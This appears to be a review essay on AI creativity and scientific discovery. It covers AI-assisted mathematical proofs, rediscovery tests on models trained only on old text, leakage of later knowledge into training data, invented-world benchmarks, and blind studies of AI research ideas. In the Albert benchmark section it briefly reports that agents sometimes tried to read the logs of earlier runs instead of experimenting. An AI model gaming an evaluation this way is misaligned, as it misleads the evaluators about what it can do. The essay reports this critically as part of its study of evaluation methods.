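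The strangest case is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is intractably hard to compute an approximate answer even slightly better than those a standard technique gives. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", a recursive construction unlike the codes that people in the field had been using.

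A code here is a way of writing information with redundancy, so that a quick test can detect errors. Inventing one is closer to forming a concept than anything in the zeta function paper. Until other people build on the new code, it is safer to count it as exploration than as a change of conceptual space, because Moshkovitz still suspected that a proof using a more natural code exists. If it does, the new code may turn out to be a detour.

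### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. His letter is unusually specific about which ideas were his and which were Claude's.

The proof descends from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov about a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which concerns the number of solutions of equations in finite number systems. A stripped-down version goes as follows. Suppose a polynomial of degree $D$ is zero at $N$ points, and that each zero is repeated $m$ times, as the zero of $(x-3)^m$ is at 3. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeats, so

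$$N m \le D, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad N \le D/m.$$

If the points are the solutions to be counted, a high multiplicity $m$ tightly limits their number. Differentiating the polynomial detects repeated zeros. The original Riemann hypothesis is about whole numbers, which have no obvious derivative, so the most powerful part of Stepanov's argument had no counterpart there.

The starting point was an earlier AI result. OpenAI's October release included a model's argument about Siegel zeros, a special kind of zero that would violate the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge writes that he immediately recognised the argument as Stepanov's without multiplicity, and the timeline in his letter begins on the day of that release.

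Alpöge then proposed combining two quite different ideas that both appeared in a simpler problem. One of the ideas was recent and made a famous relative of the Riemann hypothesis very simple to prove. He also directed the work to the right counterpart of the simpler problem in number theory.

After that, by his account, Claude "far outpaced" him. The ideas from the toy setting had led them to consider chaining theta lifts. A theta lift is an established construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries, and in the proof each lift serves the same purpose as extra multiplicity. For a weighted count of the primes up to $X$, Claude proposed a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, which means a thousand lifts for a count up to a million. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and he says there were tens of such moments.

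The decisive moment seems to have come when they obtained a multiplicity of two, using a determinant that Alpöge had been looking for by analogy. He was then confident that more lifts would give higher multiplicity, but he had not mastered much of the mathematics this required, and he presented the proof before he had learned it.

This account comes only from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge warns that for the parts where Claude was the expert, he is paraphrasing a machine-written summary that might make no sense. His job gives him a reason to credit Claude too much, but he is also a mathematician who had planned to work on this problem since he was a student, which is a strong reason to credit it too little. The rough division of work is believable, with the human supplying the direction and the guiding analogy, and Claude supplying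 many later ideas and most of the technical knowledge.

In Boden's terms, the proof began as combination and continued as exploration, pushing a known construction much further than people had thought to push it. Terence Tao's first impression, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was that the proof used the full power of modern developments in several existing theories. The proof is therefore less likely to rest on a wholly new framework, though it is too early to be sure.

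Other people did the checking, with computers. Alpöge released no readable paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had recommended asking of any such proof:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
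- Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects each step?

The Lean community certified the proof the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel also found no errors.

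The Riemann proof differs from the October results in more than scale. According to Torres's summary, Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's single prompts. The proof is more famous, but it is weaker evidence about what a model can invent on its own, because nobody knows whether Claude would have found the combination that Alpöge proposed.

### Other divisions of the work

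In fluid dynamics, people supplied more of the strategy. A famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids flow was whether a smooth flow could develop an infinite spike, called a blowup, in finite time. In September, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster proved blowup for several of these equations when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) credits the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a solution by adding small, rapidly varying corrections one after another. AI contributed significantly to the arguments, but it followed a plan that people had already developed.

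In November the pair removed the outside force for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include the fluid's viscosity. According to Tao, the proof follows one of the approaches experts had expected, which is to compute an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. Boden would call this exploration, and the people who had laid out the approach deserve a good part of the credit.

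In other cases a model supplied the leading idea and people improved on it. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network with the lowest total cost or length of links, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. For decades computer scientists had wanted a method that finds one without randomness, in time proportional to the number of possible links. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published such a method in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), reports that they said the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They describe their own role as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. This is exploration too, because the goal was old and the result is a better algorithm of a familiar type, but it involved very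 little human direction.

Several less famous papers from the same month give more detail about who contributed what. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) is about splitting a network in two so that the links between the parts have the smallest total weight, when one can learn about the network only by asking for the total weight of the links across a given split. The author wanted to know how many such questions are enough to prove that a split has the smallest total. Before using AI, the author had proved that about $n^{3/2}$ questions are enough when every pair of the $n$ points is linked. GPT-6 Astra extended this bound to all networks, then found a different argument that lowered it to about $n \log^2 n$, which is much smaller for large networks.

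For another problem in the paper, the author suggested replacing earlier researchers' approach with a different one. The model quickly worked out part of the new approach and identified the remaining obstacle, which is closer to what a capable collaborator does with someone else's idea.

In *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 found an initial algorithm and a proof that the problem is hard to solve well. The authors then simplified both. *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams–Tutte Theorem* (2026) is more interesting because the model improved the claim as well as the proof. Its authors had shown that certain networks contain nearly $k$ separate spanning trees with some desirable properties, and asked GPT-6 Astra whether they could do better. After extensive exploration, it suggested that all $k$ are possible and sketched an approach. The final proof was largely the authors' own work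 and had a substantially different structure.

Such statements are self-reports, and people may forget which hint led to which idea. But the researchers who wrote them have no obvious reason to overstate a model's contribution and understate their own, and the statements vary more than boilerplate would. No single division of credit seems typical, though according to nearly all of the statements, a person picked the problem.

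### Discoveries in the laboratory

Outside mathematics, a new idea has to be confirmed by experiment. Experiments take longer, and a model usually cannot run them by itself. Two well-documented cases date from 2025.

*Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* describes a language model with 27 billion weights that researchers at Google and Yale trained on the gene activity of individual cells, written out as text. They wanted a drug that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model predicted the effects of more than 4,000 drugs and picked out silmitasertib, which nobody had reported to have this effect. In tests on human cells, combining the drug with a low dose of the signal made the cells display about 50% more of the markers that the immune system detects. People chose the goal,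 designed the search and ran the experiment, and the model supplied the prediction by exploring a space that people had laid out in advance.

In the other case, the model did more of the reasoning. Robin, a system of language model agents from the nonprofit FutureHouse, was given the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris, and suggested drugs that might do so. People ran the experiments and Robin analysed the data. One of the drugs it suggested, the glaucoma treatment ripasudil, had this effect in cell cultures. Linking a known drug to a different disease through a shared mechanism is a combination in Boden's sense, and a useful one if the result holds up.

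Neither result shows that the treatment works in patients. Both are much less impressive than the mathematical results of 2026, but it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the models rather than the slowness of laboratory work.

### Is solving problems enough?

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) argues that proving theorems is often not the hard part of mathematics. His example is a theorem he considers his second-best result. Conjecturing the exact statement and proving it were both easy. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. One of these definitions later helped him settle a well-known conjecture. Settling it made his reputation, but he considers the definition better work.

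If Bessis is right, the record of 2026 leaves out much of what matters. People posed the problems, and posing a problem well can take real insight. For example, in November AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which says roughly that a certain kind of function always has one input with an outsized influence on its value. The conjecture is interesting because it rules out a large class of speed-ups by quantum computers. Aaronson recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he and Andris Ambainis had already shown this implication when they posed the conjecture in 2009, so the AI proof completed their argument.

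Even a list of problems takes work to prepare. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions that have become a popular test for AI, but some were ambiguous. Thomas Bloom, who collected the questions on a website, had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

But Bessis's story is also evidence against a sharp distinction between solving problems and forming concepts. His definition was what he calls a magic ingredient in the solution of a classical problem. If some hard problems can be solved only with new concepts, a system that solves enough hard problems will have to form some. The code in the Unique Games proof is a candidate for such a concept, and the new sieve in the zeta function paper may be another. The stronger theorem about spanning trees shows that a model can also improve on a question when asked.

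The record has no case of a model proposing, without a target set by people, a definition or research programme that others then found worth adopting. Such a case would be good evidence for Boden's third kind of creativity, changing the conceptual space, which nothing in the record clearly shows. The solved problems add to the counterexamples to Wyeth's claim of early 2025, but they do not refute Zahavy's claim about new physical axioms, because none of them required one. Like Wolf's demand for scientific revolutions, though, changing a conceptual space is a standard that most mathematicians never meet either.

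### Proofs that nobody understands

Another objection is that these proofs do not give mathematicians the understanding they wanted. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish logical proofs from intelligible ones. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine could check. An intelligible proof is an argument that people can grasp, explain to each other and use to make further progress. Proofs used to be both, because nobody could write a very complicated proof without first understanding the main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a model that provides only a logical proof has given an answer but has not really solved the problem.

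OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September included a written argument as well as a Lean proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the two did not correspond. The theorem is proved, since Lean accepted the formal proof, but the computer had not checked the written argument that a reader would have studied.

A few days before that announcement, Tao (2026) raised a related worry that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. The problem has little direct practical importance, so much of its value lay in the ideas people would develop while working on it.

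The length of the original Riemann proof is a poor guide to how complicated its ideas are, because much of it was apparently an accident of how the proof was first produced. A written version that Alpöge generated for his own amusement ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, had rewritten the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. Rubinstein reports that the shorter version proves exactly the same five theorems and passed every check.

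A shorter proof is still not an explanation. Rubinstein, with help from three AI systems, has drafted a 265-page guide for the zeta function case. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 simpler hypotheses but does not prove any of them outright. People have got further in explaining the October results about Siegel zeros. Tao posted a sketch of a proof within two weeks and, in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), invited other mathematicians to test the new arguments on a related, older problem to understand them better.

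De Toffoli and Duede have a good case that an unreadable proof is worth less to mathematics, but that doesn't change who came up with its ideas. A model that found the right length for a chain of theta lifts had the idea even if it explained it badly. Unreadability does make originality harder to judge. Until someone understands a proof, nobody can say with much confidence which of its ideas are new and which came from an obscure paper in the training text.

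### The attempts that failed

Published successes can also mislead when the failures go unreported. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had said each solution cost less than $2,000, but not how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2%. Leech and colleagues cite a rate of 45% for an earlier OpenAI announcement. With estimates this far apart, it was impossible to tell from the model's successes how capable it was.

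The October release was better in this respect because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. OpenAI made 4,000 attempts for 372 results, or about 11 attempts per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the full cost was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is still cheap for an advance on an open problem.

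A subtler form of the same problem is that AI companies might have picked famous problems that happened to be easy for their models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the Riemann hypothesis removes this doubt because people had said for decades beforehand that proving it would be the sign of a very capable system. Mowshowitz quotes him at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The argument is fair about the problem's difficulty, but Alpöge contributed to the proof, so it is not a clean test of the model. djbinder's ranking is better evidence against selection because it covers a hundred problems, including the 68 that had not been solved.

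A low success rate doesn't make a correct proof any less correct, and mathematicians also fail at most of what they try. But the failures are harmless only when there is a reliable way to separate them from the successes. A computer can do this with almost no human effort when a result has a complete Lean proof. People have to check the 58% of October results that lack one. For results like these, the same model's usefulness depends largely on whether it can identify which of its 4,000 answers are wrong before anyone else checks them.

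## Can a model rediscover what was hidden from it?

When a model finds a new proof, nobody can rule out that an obscure paper in its training text already contained the idea. A rediscovery test avoids this problem by keeping a known discovery out of everything the model reads and checking whether the model reaches it anyway. If the answer was in neither the training text nor the prompt, the model must have worked it out or guessed it, and a detailed theory is hard to guess.

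Such a test measures whether an idea is new to the model, which Boden distinguished from being new to history. Its results can be graded because people already know at least one right answer. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) proposed testing whether an AI agent can discover, from observations of the night sky and without human help, that the planets go around the Sun. But an ordinary language model has been trained on many texts about Copernicus, so its success would show very little.

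### The Einstein test

In May 2026, David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld proposed a stricter version, which they call the Einstein test. The developers of an AI system first submit its design and training procedure to a testing team. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough, such as special relativity, and assembles a dataset of everything people knew before it. The system can train on this dataset and consult it during the test, but must not learn from any other knowledge. The testing team tells the system which unsolved problems of the period to work on. The system stops when it announces an answer or gives up, and passes if the answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it.

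The system can also request experiments from a team of experts, who act as its research assistant. If people of the time had made the measurement or could have made it, the experts supply the data. Otherwise they reply that the apparatus of the period could not do it. The system may then design another experiment, which the experts have to carry out. This is a good feature because discoverers choose what to measure, and a system that only receives a fixed set of data can't show that it would have known what to choose.

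The proposal leaves many details unspecified, including time limits and how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce to pass. Benrimoh and colleagues warn testers not to guide the system by stressing facts that only later turned out to matter. But one of their own suggested challenges, explaining time dilation (the slowing of moving clocks), would do this. Nobody had measured it in 1905, and it is a consequence of the theory the system is supposed to find, so a prompt that mentioned it would give away much of the answer.

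Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a simpler version in February 2026, according to 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a report in Nature. He proposed training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) describes the test with a cutoff of 1901 and special relativity, from 1905, as the target. That essay predicts that any current model would fail because it would look for answers within the assumptions of its training text, but reports no experiment.

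The 1901 cutoff better tests whether a model can form a new physical principle. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and argued in print that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. In Zahavy's account, recognizing this equivalence was the leap that language models cannot make. A model with a 1911 cutoff could read about it, and would mostly have to find the right mathematics.

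### Models that have read only old text

Several people have trained models on historical text alone. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, wanted to know whether a model trained on no text later than 1900 could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. His Machina Mirabilis project produced a family of models called GPT-1900, which have about 3.3 billion weights and were trained on about 22 billion tokens.

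Hla trained the basic model further on old physics books. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, his description of one version, explains how he then used reinforcement learning to make the model reason about observations that contradicted what it had read. The prompts presented evidence such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and the model had to explain why nineteenth-century physics could not account for it. Hla also gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment.

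The best-known output is about the photoelectric effect. The model proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in quanta. But 张 reports that the idea led to nothing further and that the model failed in most cases. It could produce plausible language about physics, but it more often imitated the phrasing of its sources than grasped how the phenomena were related.

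The largest of these models, talkie, was released in April 2026 and has 13 billion weights. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They repeat Hassabis's question about general relativity and suggest testing such models on later inventions, like the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, but they don't report trying either.

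One experiment tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program. Each model was given a few example Python functions and had 100 attempts at each new problem. Models trained on old text did much worse than otherwise identical models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. The correct programs from the old-text models were all either single lines or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places, and talkie, one of the old-text models, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

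Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but they also say the ability is still far from notable. It would be even weaker evidence if the model had tried many small edits, because changing one sign is among the first edits to try. So the historical models have produced one serious attempt at modern physics, which mostly failed, and a few very short programs.

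### Leakage

Leakage is the main reason to distrust a success. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases from the training text, but it missed some. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The released version also contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such facts can get in through a wrong date in a library catalogue or a modern introduction to an old book.

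Hla had the same problem. The training text for his standard model includes some material from after 1900, as he acknowledges in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, his description of a cleaner version.

Very little leakage is enough to spoil a test, because a summary of a theory fits on a page. If one token in a million of talkie's training text came from after 1930, that would be 260,000 tokens, or about two ordinary books.

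Average measures will not reveal leaks this small. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well various models predict text from before and after their cutoffs. Talkie needs 1.14 bits to encode each byte of the earlier text and 1.61 for the later text, so it predicts the later text less well overall. Two leaked books would hardly change those numbers. A better test would ask many specific questions that only later text could answer. For a model with a cutoff of 1911, one could ask what astronomers found during the solar eclipse of 1919, which made general relativity famous.

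Modern knowledge can also enter a model during later training. Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude, to judge talkie's answers while training it to hold a conversation. After this training, an earlier version wrote in the lists typical of the web. If the judge scores modern-sounding explanations higher, it could pass on modern physics in the same way without stating any.

Telling an ordinary model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't avoid all this. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, particularly knowledge that is only indirectly connected to the question.

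### Hints and hindsight

Even if the training text doesn't contain the idea, the prompt may reveal parts of it, and the model then deserves less credit. Hla's elevator reveals a large part. His choice of anomalies is a subtler hint. Physicists in 1900 had a long list of unexplained observations and did not know which of them would overturn their theories. A model that receives only the photoelectric effect, the radiation of hot bodies and radioactive decay is in effect told which ones mattered. Telling it that its physics fails to explain them makes another hard decision for it.

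A fairer prompt would include puzzles that needed no new physics. For example, astronomers in 1911 could not explain small irregularities in the Moon's motion, which turned out to come mostly from the Earth's uneven rotation. A model that proposed a new theory of gravity for every puzzle would then get most of them wrong.

Hindsight also affects the judges. Someone who knows about quanta will notice the word "pulses" and may read more into it than the model put there. Old books describe Newton's theory that light consists of particles, so a model could produce that sentence by recombining what it had read. Einstein's idea went further by implying that the maximum energy of the electrons rises linearly with the frequency of the light, which experimenters could check. Judges should look for a testable consequence like this rather than a resemblance to the later theory.

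They could also mix the model's answers with answers from a model that had not seen the evidence, then score them all without knowing which model wrote each one. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) used some related safeguards. It registered its plans before running the tests, had two judges grade the answers, and had people audit the verdicts.

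A harder problem is that scientists adopted only one of several good ideas. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the supposed medium for light. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten just enough to cancel the expected signal. Einstein dropped the ether. Lorentz's developed theory predicts the same measurements as Einstein's, so a test that requires formally equivalent equations might have to pass Lorentz, while one that requires Einstein's concepts would fail him and any model that found a third approach that worked.

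### What a failure shows

The failures of historical models are weak evidence about language models in general, because the models are so small. GPT-1900 learned from about 22 billion tokens, while modern models often learn from trillions. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that GPT-1900 needs 1.46 bits per byte to predict text from before its cutoff. Llama 3.1, a modern model with 8 billion weights, needs 0.86, although the texts come from different periods.

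Small models also struggle with much simpler discoveries. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested whether models about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could discover the number zero from arithmetic that did not include it. None could, whether or not they had been pretrained on language. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and the models pretrained on language needed about half as many examples as the others. This is evidence that small networks do not make such a discovery unaided, but the result may not hold for current models, which can do mathematics that GPT-2 could not.

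The supply of old text limits how capable a model trained only on it can become. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Scanned pages are also worse training material than ordinary digital text. In their experiments, models trained on text from conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts.

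Two changes would make a historical model's failures more informative. Developers could give historical models reinforcement learning on computer-generated algebra and calculus problems, which would improve their reasoning without teaching them any later physics. Testers could also compare each historical model with a modern twin, a model of the same size trained on modern text, as Levine and colleagues did for their benchmarks. If the twin had been trained on text about relativity and still could not derive the theory's main results, the historical model's failure would not be evidence about its ability to invent.

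### Removing names, or using recent findings

Some researchers use a large modern model and disguise the discovery instead. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) rewrites landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles, without the terminology of their fields, and asks models to reconstruct the technical solutions. This method can test the best models, but it works only if the model cannot recognise the discovery.

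*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested how much renaming a theory's terms affects a model's answers. A model with 20 billion weights had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the accepted theory, in three historical cases and two invented ones. Its accuracy fell from 87% with the original names to 48%, about the same as guessing, when the researchers renamed every term. But on relativity against Lorentz's ether it scored 100% in both conditions, probably because it could recognize the episode from the equations.

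The researchers conclude that the model behaves as if it were recalling rather than judging. But accuracy fell from 83% to 25% even on their made-up cases, which the model could not have read about. Meaningful names seem to help a model both understand a problem and recall its answer, so a low score on a disguised puzzle may be partly due to the disguise.

Another option is to test models on findings too recent for them to have seen. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, did this with two models with knowledge cutoffs in June and August 2024. In one task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of a crystal structure that did not reveal its composition. It had to give the exact formula of a material that entered a public database after November 2024. In the other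 task, it had to find the single change to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would produce a specified activity in three cell types. Only an exact match counted, and the model had either one attempt or 16.

They wanted to know which training data make such discoveries more likely. If a birdwatcher has seen many species exactly once, there are probably many others the birdwatcher has not seen. Similarly, if a share $\mu$ of the training examples are of a kind that appears only once, the chance that the next example is of an unseen kind is about $\mu$.

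Most unseen statements are false, but some are plausible. Suppose that each plausible one is true with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and that a share $\rho$ of the model's unseen output is not even plausible. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that, for a large training set and a model whose probabilities match reality well, the expected probability $D$ of producing a true discovery satisfies roughly

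$$\alpha(1-\rho)\mu \;\le\; D \;\le\; \beta\mu.$$

By the same reasoning, if plausible guesses are true half the time, the model can expect one falsehood for every discovery. If it never risked such errors, it would not discover anything.

In the experiments, training sets with more one-off examples led to more discoveries, for both models and both tasks. This held even when the researchers kept the variety of chemical systems constant. Repeating the same training data three or five times made the model's confidence less accurate, and the effect disappeared.

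These are real rediscoveries in that the models could not have read the answers. But they are a modest form of invention, because the models had trained on thousands of similar examples and had information about which elements to use. In Boden's terms, they explored a space that people had laid out. The scoring is also strict. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no credit for a different material with the required properties.

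### Invented worlds

A tester can avoid relying on history by making up a world with its own laws. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes the agency's Albert benchmark, which has five such simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five rules that differ from those on Earth, and ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of training text.

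Albert is a harness that calls a language model in several roles. An Explorer makes the first observations. A Theorist proposes hypotheses with experiments to test them, a Director chooses one, and a Technician runs the experiment using three to six simulated instruments. If the log gets too long, a Chronicler condenses it. The loop continues until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours pass.

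In June 2026, GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every relationship in the causal world, and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in any of the other three worlds. The models could not have memorised the rules, so the results are decent evidence of discovery by experiment. However, ARIA worries that worlds built with help from models may favour them.

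The scores are probably too generous, though. ARIA took the best of three runs in each world and did not penalise wrong rules, so an agent could gain by submitting many guesses. Language models also graded the results, although two different models agreed and people checked many of the grades. Leakage was also a problem in early runs, when agents that could see the logs of previous attempts sometimes tried to read them instead of doing experiments, so ARIA had to isolate each run.

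*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) avoids most of these weaknesses. A program generates worlds from secret random seeds and, in many domains, discards those whose equations match one of 300 known laws. The agent has a budget for experiments. It writes its theory as a short program, and a standard procedure estimates the numerical constants. The score depends only on how well the theory predicts experiments the agent has not seen, including ones with unfamiliar interventions, more extreme conditions or much longer runs. In most worlds, a theory passes if its average error is below a tenth of the normal variation, even on the hardest group of these experiments.

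The agent does not know in advance which quantities the theory needs. In one ecology world, it can measure two populations, but they affect each other only through two unmeasured resources. Each resource feeds one population and is used up by the other. To predict what will happen, the agent has to come up with something like those resources.

GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. Seven other models each solved between 17 and 24. On the 64 worlds without randomness, GPT-6 Astra solved 39, while a set of conventional equation-finding and neural network methods solved 14 between them.

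Most failures came from a wrong theory rather than too little evidence. In 268 of 490 failed attempts, the true equations passed when Ji and colleagues fitted them to the experiments the agent had run. When revising their theories, agents also tended to favor a better fit to existing data over better predictions. DeepSeek's final theory of one ecology world had 76% less error than its first on the data it had collected, but its prediction for an unseen experiment was far off. 张 describes a similar failure in which a model trained on simulated planetary orbits produced a different wrong law of gravity for each planetary system.

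Of the 230 theories that passed, 224 used different terms from the true equations, and 25 had a different number of unmeasured quantities. A judge looking for the original answer might have rejected many of them.

Unsatz is evidence against a broad version of Zahavy's claim that models cannot invent explanations, because its agents found explanations that no text contained. But the agents built them from a fixed set of mathematical functions and, unlike Einstein, knew that those functions were sufficient.

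### A test to run

The most useful next test would check whether a model proposes an unmeasured quantity when the evidence requires one and leaves it out otherwise. The Unsatz method needs only a few additions:

1. After developers have fixed the model's weights, a program generates 40 worlds from a secret seed. Each has two or three measured quantities that affect one another through an unmeasured one.
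2. For each world, the program makes a twin in which the measured quantities affect one another directly. The agent gets the same description of both. The program discards a pair if the true equations cannot pass with affordable experiments, or if the twin's equations, with new constants, also pass in the original world.
3. The agent makes five independent attempts at each of the 80 worlds, without internet access or old logs. It can spend twice what the affordable experiments cost, and its theory may contain up to 16 adjustable constants.
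4. A control agent, using the same model, sees the description but no data. The standard procedure fits its theories to the experiments that the first agent bought.
5. A computer scores every theory on unseen experiments, using the Unsatz threshold. A world counts as solved if at least three of the five attempts pass.

The testers would publish the criteria for success in advance. The agent should solve at least 16 of the 40 worlds with an unmeasured quantity, and the control agent no more than four. The agent's final theories should also include an unmeasured quantity at least twice as often in those worlds as in their twins. This last criterion does not require any theory to match the original, since a different theory may work equally well.

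Success would show that the model can hypothesize something unobserved to explain the evidence. The model could not have recalled the answer, because the worlds did not exist during training, and nobody would have chosen the evidence with the answer in mind. Success would not show that the model could have discovered relativity, which also required doubting an assumption that everyone shared and deciding that the problem was worth years of work.

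If the agent failed, the testers could check the true equations against the data it had collected. If the equations passed, the agent had the evidence but missed the idea; if they did not, it had chosen its experiments badly. An agent that proposed unmeasured quantities equally often in both kinds of world would be imitating the form of a deep explanation, as the imitation hypothesis predicts. If the control agent did as well as the one with data, the descriptions would be giving away the answers, and the testers would have to rewrite them before drawing any conclusion about the model.

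## Are the research ideas that models propose original, and can models pick out the good ones?

Most research ideas have neither a proof that a computer can check nor a known answer to compare them with. If a model suggests a way to make chatbots less biased, someone has to judge whether the idea is new and whether it deserves months of work. Experts often find models' proposals novel, but there is less evidence that the proposals are good or that models can tell which ones are.

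### Before and after the experiments

For the first large blind comparison, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Of these, 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The model's ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent retrieved papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The reviewers rated the agent's ideas as more novel than the experts', though slightly less feasible.

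The same team then tested what happened when people carried out the ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, then each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but had to keep the proposed method. 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, were as follows.

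| | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, which put the human ideas ahead. But with only 43 ideas, none of the final differences was statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas' lead disappeared, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

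Part of the explanation is that the model proposed studies that were too expensive to run. Six of its proposals called for human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, but removing those six ideas did not change the conclusions. A more important reason is that reviewers who read only a proposal tended to assume the method would work. Once they had results, they commented on those instead. For example, one reviewer marked down an AI idea because it barely improved on a basic prompt asking for empathy.

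The agent's tournament may have made the drop larger. It picked a few proposals out of thousands by how good they looked on paper, which favours ideas that look better than they are. The human ideas were not selected this way.

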